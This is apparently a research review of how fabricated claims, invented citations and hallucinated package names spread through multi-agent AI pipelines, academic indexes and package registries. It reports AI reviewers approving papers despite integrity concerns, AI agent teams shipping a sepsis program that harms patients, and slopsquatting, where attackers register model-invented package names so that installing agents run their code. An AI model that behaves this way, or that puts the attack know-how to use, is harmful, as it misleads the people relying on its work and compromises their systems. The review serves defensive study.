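In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 two-agent chains and 250 three-agent chains on ten general topics, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. They used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. They split each answer into individual claims and gave each claim an error score between 0 and 1, based on its similarity to a list of reference facts and a judge model's rating. In the three-agent chains, the average error score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

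An agent can lower this average by correcting a false claim or by deleting it. Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims from one agent to the next and found that agents corrected 35.2%, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% as false as before and made 7.3% worse. Agents deleted another 11.4%, and in 3.8% of cases they spoiled or removed a claim that had been true. The later answers contained less error by this average, but their factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769.

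The published figures also suggest that in the main runs GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. LLaMA's average score over the whole experiment, 0.272413, equals the third agent's average to six decimal places. GPT-5.3's average, 0.417564, is exactly the mean of the first agents' scores in the two kinds of chain. DeepSeek-V3 supplied 500 answers, as many as there were second agents. This fixed order is a problem with the design, because the fall in scores could come from the handoffs or merely from LLaMA scoring lower in any position.

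Further runs with the models in all six orders help to separate the two. The final score was 0.263 or 0.271 when LLaMA came last, 0.286 or 0.304 when DeepSeek-V3 did, and 0.326 or 0.338 when GPT-5.3 did, so the choice of model matters a good deal. But GPT-5.3 still scored about 0.09 lower in last place than in first, a little over half the fall in the main runs. In another comparison, a single model that revised its own answer scored 0.371, against 0.418 for one that answered once. Passing work along probably still brings some real improvement, though much less than in the headline figures.

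Jamshidi and colleagues also describe runs in which they inserted false claims at the start, and runs with longer chains of five and seven agents. The paper gives no separate results for these runs, so they can't be compared directly with Singh and Pawar's.

The two studies are still compatible, because their agents had different information. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, so the third could compare two drafts. Singh and Pawar's agents saw only the previous agent's text. The subjects also differed. Photosynthesis appears thousands of times in a model's training data, so the model can correct another agent's mistake about it without consulting a source, but it is unlikely to have learned what Boeing spent in a given year.

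An invented paper is more like the Boeing figure. The analyst won't recognise Hallworth and Iyer's study, but it wouldn't recognise most real studies of office plants either, so the paper being unfamiliar is little evidence that it's fake. Showing a third agent every earlier draft might not help, because if the searcher and the analyst both mention the paper, the third agent could easily take the repetition for confirmation.

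### Why the next agent accepts the reference

#### No look-up, or no duty to look up

The simplest reason a false reference survives a handoff is that the next agent can't check it, because its developer gave it no source documents or search tool. Even an agent that can look up a reference may not do so.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted errors into 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers and tested how many of the errors AI reviewing systems caught. The citation errors misreported real works, for instance by reversing a cited conclusion, so the test did not cover references to works that don't exist. On the astrophysics papers, the researchers' own system, which always retrieves and reads the cited works, caught 46.7% of the citation errors. The next best system, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, caught 26.7%. It could download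 papers but had no fixed step that made it do so.

The advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers. The three best systems caught 58 to 60%, and the one with compulsory retrieval caught 53.3%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had already learned that literature better, though having learned the real literature does not help with an invented paper.

#### Deference to a cited source

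A claim with a source attached may also be more persuasive. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) repeated trivia questions that models had answered correctly, adding a note that attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". Seven of the eight models, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro, switched to the wrong answer on 45 to 88% of the questions. In the five open-weight models, whose internal values researchers can inspect, a hedged note had the least effect and the "verified" note had the most.

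Most of the models accepted the same wrong answer less often when it came from a user claiming to be an expert than when it came from a source. To find out why, Kumar and Chopra examined three of the open-weight models and found one pattern of internal activity associated with a source's endorsement and another associated with a user's. Removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user pattern cut it by at most 11. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore have little effect on how often it agrees with wrong sources.

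In a pipeline, the analyst receives "Hallworth and Iyer (2021) found an 18% fall", which is more like a statement from a source than a user's opinion. Kumar and Chopra did not test agents at work, and their notes named no paper, so this is an inference.

Experiments with invented citations have had less uniform results. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Some claims came with a real citation, some with an invented author, venue and year, and some with none. If models believed any claim with a citation, invented citations would lead to more errors on false claims and fewer on true ones.

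In every model, invented citations raised the error rate on true claims, by 3 to 22 percentage points. On false claims, the results varied. Errors rose by up to 4.6 points in two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, barely changed in DeepSeek V3.2, and fell by 6.5 to 13.9 points in Llama 3.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Those last three seem to have become more likely to reject any claim with a citation, true or false. Half of the citations came from the wrong field, such as a law journal for a claim about science, which may have contributed to this.

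Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models, so the effect didn't come from spotting fakes. The journal's standing made no consistent difference to a citation's influence. Khurana and colleagues describe the overall effect as a response to authority, but their results fit that description poorly for some models. A developer can't assume that a downstream agent will trust a fabricated citation, or that an agent that questions one does so because it is fabricated.

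Models that judge other models' work also respond to labels. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) tested this by adding book citations, website references and quotations from famous people to the answers being judged. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between pairs of answers labelled with invented origins. Both models favoured answers labelled as an expert's, then those labelled as an ordinary person's, and last those labelled as a language model's or an unknown author's.

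Even a reviewer that notices a problem may not stop it. In *BadScientist* (2025), AI reviewers assessing fabricated research papers frequently raised concerns about integrity and still recommended acceptance. A reviewer agent in a pipeline could likewise note that it can't confirm the 2021 study and then approve the report. The claim would go through unless the pipeline was set up to halt when a reviewer raised such a concern.

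#### Weaker checking in teams

An agent may also check less because it is one of several. Psychologists call people's tendency to leave a problem to others in their group "diffusion of responsibility". In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in AI agents by giving the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

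In one job, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of detecting at least 95% of cases and a cost goal that made this impossible, so the agents had to balance the two. With Claude Mythos Preview, the detection rate of the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, about 5 with Opus 4.1, and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models don't always show a larger gap. In a second job, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

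Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the agents' transcripts. On the sepsis job, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix the harm when they did notice. Across the models, single agents had an average advantage of 24 points, which shrank to about 4 when the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. This is good evidence that checking matters, although this kind of adjustment can't prove cause and effect, and the link was weaker for the recommender.

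Neither adding reviewers nor setting up a group chat reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. The document by itself hardly affected how often agents tested the program, but it seems to have made their decisions more cautious.

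None of these results involved references, and a low score on the sepsis job was partly a choice about costs, whereas nobody has a reason to want a false citation. But the plant-wall pipeline divides labour in a similar way. The analyst analyses, the writer writes, and neither has instructions to look up a DOI. The corresponding remedy would be to make one agent responsible for every reference in the report and let it delete claims from any draft. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the results suggest that just adding a second reviewer would be a poor substitute.

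### What carries over to references

When an analyst agent adds, divides and rounds false figures, the original numbers become harder to recover at each handoff. With a false reference, an agent either copies the DOI, garbles it or leaves it out. As long as every agent copies it correctly, a program can look it up as easily at the last handoff as at the first, so the gradual decline that Singh and Pawar measured should not occur. The reference suddenly becomes harder to check when an agent leaves the DOI out of a summary.

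In the plant-wall example, that happens at once, because the analyst passes on only the authors and the year. A check at the first handoff is therefore the safe choice for references too, though for a different reason. Developers could instead require each agent to pass on the full reference, which would keep a late check possible. Singh and Pawar did not test this kind of handoff and list citation passing among the alternatives that still need a trial. Even with full references, an early check would save work by stopping the analyst from calculating 540 days from a study that doesn't exist.

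References are also easier to check than figures, because a public registry can show at least whether a paper exists. Singh and Pawar had to supply that kind of answer to their checks themselves.

However, dropping a false figure removes the error, while dropping a fabricated reference often leaves its claim behind, looking like common knowledge, as in the reviewer's "Research shows". The 39.3% of false figures that vanished without checks in Singh and Pawar's pipeline, and the claims that agents deleted in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, therefore aren't evidence that pipelines clean up references by themselves. An experiment on references would have to count the reference and its claim separately.

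*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a count. It studied three open-source research systems in ordinary operation, in which several agents search and take notes and a lead agent, the orchestrator, writes the report. To find where each fault began, the researchers compared samples of each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. The judge model they used for these comparisons agreed with human annotators on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

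In Nvidia's AI-Q system, agents that copied passages from a single document made mistakes in 3.8% of cases. The researcher agents, which combined several documents into notes, made mistakes in 70.8% of sentences. Yet the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were claims with no support in its material, and the rest were citation errors, such as leaving out a source or using a statement that had none. In a second system, MS-Agent, some final reports cited the internal number of another agent's notes instead of a source, and readers can't look that number up.

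Some errors did pass through a system from start to finish. In one case, a searcher made up a claim and two later agents passed it on unchanged. In another, agents copied statistics from one another word for word, together with a citation that had never supported them.

Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's orchestrator passages from the cited pages instead of the researchers' notes. The share of claims that their citations supported rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on 50 questions. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information raised it to 69.6%. Both gains are uncertain because each of these figures has a standard error of three to four points. The study also can't show how invented links spread, because Hirsch and colleagues scored the reports only after removing any address that the system had not retrieved.

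Developers also can't rely on agents to copy identifiers correctly. Rao and colleagues cite work by Ram (2025), who found that citations changed substantially from one turn of a conversation to the next, even when the topic stayed the same. Across four versions of Llama, between 29% and 86% of the citations were fabricated. These results come from conversations rather than pipelines, but in both, a model writes out a reference again with the earlier text in its context, so a real DOI could turn into a false one at a handoff.

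A program can guard against this by comparing the identifiers in an agent's output with those the agent received. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), a paper on AI agents in the Earth sciences, describes a literature review in which 7 of the 21 DOIs cited were not in any of the agent's search results. The developers now check every DOI in an agent's output against the sources it retrieved. This check requires no knowledge of the subject, but it also flags real papers that the agent recalled from memory.

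Asking a second model for the same source might also expose an invented paper, much as asking the same model twice can. This check would work less well for software packages, because different models sometimes invent the same package name.

Testing all this directly would not be hard. Researchers could place known fabrications among real references in the searcher's output and record, after each handoff, whether the identifier, author names and claim were still there. Some runs would give the later agents a look-up tool, and others would also require them to use it. Each model would need to work in every position, to avoid the confusion in Jamshidi and colleagues' main runs. A check at the end would need the same power to correct the report as a check at a handoff.

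## How fabricated references enter shared records and come back as evidence

Suppose the company in the plant-wall example publishes its report on its website with the Hallworth and Iyer citation still in it, and a search engine indexes the page. Months later, another company's agent searching for evidence about office plants finds the report and copies the citation into its own company's report. A third agent that finds both reports may conclude that two sources have independently confirmed the study, although both citations come from the same fabricated reference.

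A citation copied from another adds no new evidence that the cited paper exists. Suppose a published citation is 20 times as likely to appear if the cited paper exists as if it doesn't. If two authors each found the paper independently, their citations multiply the odds that it exists by 20 × 20 = 400. If the second author copied the first, the two citations multiply the odds by only 20, but the reference lists look the same in both cases.

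A fabricated reference may also come back if a developer trains a new model on documents that contain it, but this is still conjecture. Researchers have counted the fabricated references that reach publication and have begun to track those that reach search indexes. The evidence that AI systems then find and repeat them comes from a few documented cases.

### References that match no known work

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, extracting 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. Three of these, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, host preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, archives biomedical journal articles.

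A program searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of research, and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic references, which left 2.33% unmatched. Reading the titles more accurately cut that to 1.54%. The researchers looked up the remaining titles in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if it had a clearly matching record there, or if several papers consistently cited a work with the same title.

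Many of the references that still matched nothing were real works that the catalogues lacked or the software had misread. But the unmatched share had been fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated that level as the normal error rate of their method and counted only the excess. In simplified form,

hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

They estimated this with a regression for each collection. The method gives a total, but it can't show which particular references are fabricated.

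| Collection | Papers examined | Hallucinated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues' data ended in August 2025. Assuming the trends continued to December, they estimate 146,932 hallucinated references in the four collections for the whole year. Almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a random tenth of recent papers and evidently scaled up the result.

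Sampling error matters less than the assumption that the baseline would have stayed level without language models. Catalogues take time to add new papers, for instance, so the newest manuscripts may cite more real works that are not yet listed. The Google Scholar search should have caught many of these. Zhao and colleagues consider their total a lower bound because they tolerated spelling and formatting errors and checked only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors would have passed.

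Other results support their view that language models caused most of the rise. Across arXiv's subfields, the hallucination rate was correlated with the estimated use of language models in abstracts (r = 0.441), which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers showed the same association. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and Zhao and colleagues tentatively link it to the arrival of AI search and research assistants. But models with search invent fewer references than models without it, so if these tools drove the increase, it was probably because many more authors were letting AI find their sources.

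The invented references were spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. An editor who looks for obviously bogus papers will therefore miss most of the invented references. Papers with hallucinated references tended to come from small teams and less experienced authors. On arXiv, the last authors on these papers had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers.

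Invented references also tend to credit well-known people, so a familiar name is poor evidence that a paper exists. The real researchers named in invented references had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable genuine references.

### What moderators and journals let through

Volunteer moderators and automated tools screen submissions to arXiv. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and found a hallucination rate of 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent citations submitted to arXiv got through. arXiv's moderation does not systematically examine reference lists, so this figure doesn't measure how well a reference check works. Moderators stopped the rest mostly by rejecting manuscripts that had other faults.

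Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The comparison leaves out preprints that journals rejected, so journals may stop more fabricated references than this figure suggests. It also doesn't show who removed the other 14.7%, since a reviewer may have noticed them or the authors may have cut the passage for another reason.

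The most influential tenth of journals in PubMed Central had much lower rates of invented references, and the least influential tenth had higher ones. In between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend, so an agent that prefers more influential journals gains little protection unless it uses only the top tenth. The risk for any single reference is still small, since about one in 370 references in PubMed Central (0.27%) was invented.

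### The *Lancet* audit

For *Fabricated citations*, a research letter in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues (2026) used a program to search for individual fabricated references in 2.5 million open-access papers that PubMed Central had published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. The program found 4,046 in 2,810 papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland, which took part in the study.

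About one paper in 2,828 from 2023 had at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from early 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). The widely quoted twelvefold increase is based on a different measure, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

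Most affected papers had one or two fabricated references, but 246 had at least three. In a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of 30 references were invented, each suited to the topic and attributed to real urologists. The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. This is worrying because doctors and research agents often read reviews first and trust that the reviewers have read the underlying studies.

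To find fabrications, the program looked up the PubMed record number attached to each reference and compared the record with the citation. If the two didn't match, it applied several filters to reduce false alarms, then searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. It counted the reference as fabricated if the title appeared in none of them, and as an ordinary error if the title existed.

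The researchers put the program's precision at 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references it flagged may not have been fabricated. As Practical Neurology points out, they did not estimate recall, the share of all fabrications that the program found. The researchers also can't tell how many of the references came from language models. They mention paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as another possible source. One pair of authors had 15 fabricated references in 11 papers in a single surgical journal.

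Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive in August 2025 alone is about twice the *Lancet* audit's total for more than three years. The audit verified about 39 references per paper, so its rate for the end of 2025 works out to roughly 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' rate is 0.27%, about 20 times as high.

Most of the gap probably arises because the two groups could check different references. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the *Lancet* audit left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed number. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number, so many invented references must have been excluded. The audit could find one only if a person or software had given it another paper's number. Zhao and colleagues searched by title, so they didn't need a number, but their excess may include some real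 works that are hard to find. The *Lancet* figures are therefore best read as a minimum, and the two sets of rates can't be averaged or joined into one trend.

By the time of the *Lancet* audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers it identified. About 45 had received a correction, retraction or other response. Other articles had already repeated some of the fabricated citations, and some appeared in systematic reviews that inform clinical care, according to the University of Eastern Finland.

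### Conference papers

Audits of computer science papers have found the same recent increase. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025, and checked by hand each reference that their software couldn't match. They found nearly 300 papers with at least one hallucinated citation. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, wrote in a summary that almost all were from 2025 and half were from EMNLP 2025, the latest conference in the set. The affected EMNLP papers were about 3.5% of the papers at that conference.

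*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 hallucinated references in 14 computing education papers, all of them recent. One paper contained seven. At SIGCSE TS, a major conference in the field, the number rose sharply between 2025 and 2026. The counts are small, and the researchers included only references they could show to be fabricated.

Much of the disagreement between audits of the same papers comes from differing definitions. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, report that roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025 had at least two likely hallucinated references. GPTZero found faulty citations in only 53 of the 4,841 NeurIPS papers it scanned, or about one in 90, according to Ansari. Russinovich and colleagues also count real titles with substantially wrong author lists, so their figure covers more than references to non-existent papers. GPTZero's expert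 review probably also removed some doubtful cases.

Authors may also pass on one another's errors. *GhostCite* (2026), an analysis of citation validity, surveyed 97 researchers and found that 41.5% admitted to pasting reference entries into their papers without checking them. An author who copies an entry from a colleague's file spreads any fabrication in it, even without using AI.

### Records with no document behind them

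Once a paper is public, search services process its reference list. According to Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, a citation index collects papers, extracts their references, tries to match each reference to a work it already holds, and adds up the matches to produce citation counts.

Services differ in how they handle a reference that matches no existing record. Google Scholar may create a new record from the reference alone and label it "CITATION". This provides records for many real books and print-only reports that are not online, but it can also create a record for an invented paper. Such a record has no abstract and usually no link to a text, yet it gathers citations like any other. Tay suspects that Google Scholar waits until several papers have cited a work before creating a record for it.

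Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries, which they could not link to any real publication but which other papers already cited. The rate rose steeply after 2024 in all four collections. This is the best evidence that fabricated references are entering the tools people use to check references, though some entries may describe real works that are hard to find.

These records make it harder to catch a fabricated reference by searching for its title. Before a record appears, an agent's search finds nothing, which gives it reason to be suspicious. Afterwards the agent finds a title, authors and a citation count, even though the only evidence for the paper is that other people have cited it. Few AI systems can search Google Scholar directly, because it blocks automated visitors, but Tay notes that its records end up in library catalogues, reference managers and academic social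 networks. Some library systems turn any reference into a catalogue page, with a button for requesting a copy.

Zhao and colleagues' own method has this weakness. They accepted a reference if several papers consistently cited the same title, which was sensible because it avoided counting genuine works that survive only in reference lists as fabricated. But the same rule excludes an invented paper from their count once enough papers have cited it, so their estimate is most likely to miss the fabrications that have spread furthest.

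As far as Tay can tell, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar avoid the problem by showing only references that match a work they hold. But if their matching is too loose, they may link an invented reference to a real paper with a similar title, which gives that paper an extra citation and sends later readers to the wrong source. Checkers that test whether a record matches the citation can catch some of these false links.

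### Three false items that people and machines repeated

A non-existent paper can spread without AI. Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017), in *The mystery of the phantom reference*, investigated an article that nearly 400 papers had cited but nobody had written. Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format one, and Kroonenberg had noticed it in the author guidelines of one of the publisher's journals. Harzing (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, blames the citations on careless writing and quality control, and possibly on a fault in referencing or proofing software. ChatGPT appeared five years after the investigation, so language models can't explain those citations.

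#### A paper its supposed author never wrote

AI was involved in a more recent case. In December 2025 Ben Williamson, who edits an academic journal, received a manuscript citing a 2021 paper, "Education governance and datafication", that he was supposed to have written but hadn't. He searched for the title and found another version of the reference, dated 2022, with a different journal and his colleague Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. That paper didn't exist either. *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (Pam, 2026) reproduces the opening of Williamson's blog post about the case.

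When Tay examined the Google Scholar record for the supposed paper by Williamson and Piattoeva, it listed 43 citations. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, which would suggest that the reference began as a human error. Tay warns that these papers came from very poor sources and that their dates may be wrong. A paper from 2019 couldn't have cited either version that Williamson found, so either its date is wrong or an earlier version existed. Nobody has established who or what invented the reference.

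Tay then asked the free version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the paper. It replied confidently that the paper existed and gave as its source a web page from another journal that had cited the invented paper. This case shows the whole loop apart from training, because an AI system used a published citation as evidence that a nonexistent paper was real. The paid version, which reasons for longer, sometimes recognised the fake after finding a social media post that exposed it, but the result changed with the wording of the question.

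The 43 citations probably have several origins. Some authors may have copied the Google Scholar record or another paper's reference list, and some chatbots may have found the title on the web. A model could also have invented the same title again. Williamson has published in one of the journals named and writes about education, governance and datafication, so a model asked for his work on these subjects could easily combine the three words. Zhao and colleagues' method can measure how many invented references exist, but it can't distinguish copying from repeated invention.

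#### A disease made up as a test

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team published two blog posts and two preprints about bixonimania, an eye condition they had invented and attributed to blue light from screens. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the clues they left that it was fake. The lead author's name means roughly "lying loser", the acknowledgements thank a colleague at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one preprint states that the entire paper is made up.

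By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was saying that blue light caused it. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched. Some of these answers responded to questions that named the disease, which can lead a model to treat it as real, but others responded to questions about discoloured eyelids.

The experiment was meant to show how training data shapes a model's answers, but the timing suggests that at least some of the answers came from search. Developers usually finish collecting training text months before they release a model, and the chatbots gave their answers at most a few months after the first posts. Smithsonian magazine's account doesn't establish whether each chatbot drew on training data or search.

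The disease also reached a medical journal. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied dark skin around the eyes in 250 patients. *Cureus* published their paper in November 2024 and retracted it on 30 March 2026 because of three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease" (retraction notice, 2026). The notice doesn't name the disease, though bixonimania fits the subject and the date. The authors disagree with the retraction. The notice doesn't mention AI use, so it is unclear whether a chatbot suggested the reference or the authors found it themselves.

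The bixonimania preprints were real documents until the server took them down, so references to them were not fabricated in the sense used here. A program that only checked whether the source existed would have approved those references, although anyone who opened the preprints would have seen immediately that they were a joke.

### Whether training completes the loop

Zhao and colleagues argue that models trained on open-access papers will learn today's invented references and produce them again. They did not test this. Tay doubts this happens often, because any one invented reference makes up a tiny fraction of the training text, and he knows of no study that has looked for the effect.

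Research on how models recall real papers suggests that both could be partly right. Models recall a reference better when more papers cite it, so they probably can't recall an invented one that appears in a single paper. But they may well recall a non-existent article with 400 citations about as reliably as a genuine article with the same number, since nothing in the reference lists distinguishes the two.

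Tay suggests checking whether models produce well-known phantom references more often than one would expect. Such a test would have to rule out the possibility that a model invented the same reference independently. A reference with an odd title and several arbitrary details, such as a volume and page number, would therefore be a better choice than "Education governance and datafication", a title a model could arrive at by chance. Researchers could ask for the reference with web search turned off and compare models trained before and after it first appeared. If only the later models produced the exact details, training would be the likely cause.

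Training on papers with invented references may also make a model more likely to invent new ones, even if it never repeats a particular title. But models already write invented references fluently, and these make up well under 1% of references in most collections, so the added training seems unlikely to matter much.

### Penalties for authors

arXiv has made authors responsible for fabricated references, however they arise. On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for anyone who submits a paper with unchecked AI-generated content, including hallucinated citations, according to GPTZero. Authors may still use language models to draft, edit or analyse. A moderator must find "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check the output, and a section chair must confirm it, as The Next Web reports. Leftover instructions from a chatbot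 also count as evidence.

After the year-long ban ends, an author's later papers must still be accepted elsewhere before arXiv will take them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The rule was still in force in July 2026, when arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained it to CERN Courier. arXiv does not appear to have published how many authors it has banned.

Research-integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it widely, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 3,353 hallucinated references appeared on arXiv in August 2025. Confirming that many every month, at ten minutes each, would take about 560 hours a month. Requiring incontrovertible evidence protects honest authors who cite obscure works, but it also means that moderators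 will mostly catch blatant cases, and most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones.

Universities and funders can impose a heavier penalty if they classify an invented reference as research misconduct, which usually means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* rules out plagiarism, because an invented citation takes no credit from a real work. Ordinary citations are not data, so inventing one would not normally count as fabricating data either. The paper argues that this changes when the citations serve as data. A systematic review is one example, since the studies it cites are the evidence it analyses.

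Penalties work only after somebody has found a fabricated reference, and checking before publication is cheap. The program that Russinovich and colleagues built cost about four cents per paper to run in one conference-wide scan. At that price, NeurIPS could have checked all 5,290 papers it accepted in 2025 for roughly $210, plus the time people would need to review what the program flagged.

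## How an invented package name becomes installed code

A computer tries to install an invented package as soon as somebody runs the install command, whereas a manager who reads the plant-wall report can still doubt its citation. Suppose the company also wants charts of its sick-leave records. A coding agent writes a short Python program and a list of the packages it needs. One name on the list sounds like a charting package, but no such package exists. A second agent, with access to the company's server, receives the list and runs the install command for everything on it.

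### What a package manager does with a name

A package manager, such as pip for Python or npm for JavaScript, is the program that carries out an install command. By default, it fetches the latest version of the named package, as Li and Gao (2025) explain in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*. It also downloads any packages that the named package depends on.

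The downloaded code can start running during installation or when a program imports (loads) the package. It can run during installation because an npm package can include scripts for the installer to run. According to *npms defaults are bad* (2026), npm used to run these scripts for every package, including indirect dependencies, although very few packages need them. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced that npm version 12, released in July 2026, runs them only if the user allows it.

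A name on a dependency list is both a claim that a suitable package exists and an instruction to fetch it. A reader who checks an invented paper a week late can still withdraw the claim, but if the invention is a package, a stranger's code may already have run by then. The result depends on what the registry holds under that name when the package is fetched.

| Registered under the name | What happens |
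|---|---|
| Nothing | The installation fails with a "not found" error |
| A harmless placeholder | The installation succeeds, but the program doesn't work |
| A genuine package for another purpose | The installation succeeds, but the program probably doesn't work |
| An attacker's package | The attacker's code runs with the installer's permissions |

The outcome can change from the first row to the last without anyone editing the list.

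### Slopsquatting

Slopsquatting is the practice of registering a package name that language models invent, so that people or agents who trust the model install it. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word and Andrew Nesbitt popularised it, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). It is a variant of typosquatting, which means registering a name one or two letters away from a popular package's and waiting until somebody mistypes the real name.

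Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that the attacker needs very little. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the model or contact the victim.

The attack works only if models give the same false name to other users. Such repetition is less of a risk with papers, since a model asked again for a source tends to invent a different one. Package names are short and follow conventions, so models invent the same ones repeatedly. In Churilov's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned invented packages 1,098 times but used only 605 different names.

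### One agent lists, another installs

In an example from Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting*, a program written by a coding agent stopped with an error, and the agent recommended installing a missing package to fix it. The package did not exist, so the installation failed. A programmer at the keyboard would see that failure and might doubt the recommendation.

In the company's pipeline, only the second agent sees the error, and its task is to get the program running. It might report the problem, or it might try a similar name, which could also be invented. If an attacker has already registered the name, neither agent sees an error.

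The plant-wall citation became hard to check because the analyst dropped its DOI. A package name, by contrast, has to reach the installer letter for letter or the installation won't work. But the list doesn't record whether the first agent looked the package up or recalled it from memory. The program can also make an invented package seem real. Li and Gao note that models often supply detailed examples of how to use a component they have made up, including its functions and their parameters.

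A handoff can put the wrong package on a server even when the code is correct and neither agent has invented a name. In Python, the name used to import a package can differ from the name used to install it. For instance, programs import the PDF tool `tabula-py` as `tabula`. If the coding agent passes on only the program, and the second agent uses the import lines to decide what to install, the second agent may install `tabula`. Schipper (2026) found in *Slopsquatting* that `tabula` is an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last updated in November 2012.

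A malicious package can do more damage when an agent installs it unattended. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that the attacker's code may run in the agent's environment, where it could steal data, open network connections and compromise later stages of the software pipeline. Build servers often hold passwords and access keys that an agent writing a dependency list would never need.

### How often models invent package names

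The standard baseline is *We have a package for you!* by Spracklen and colleagues (USENIX Security 2025). They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models from 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The models invented 205,474 different names.

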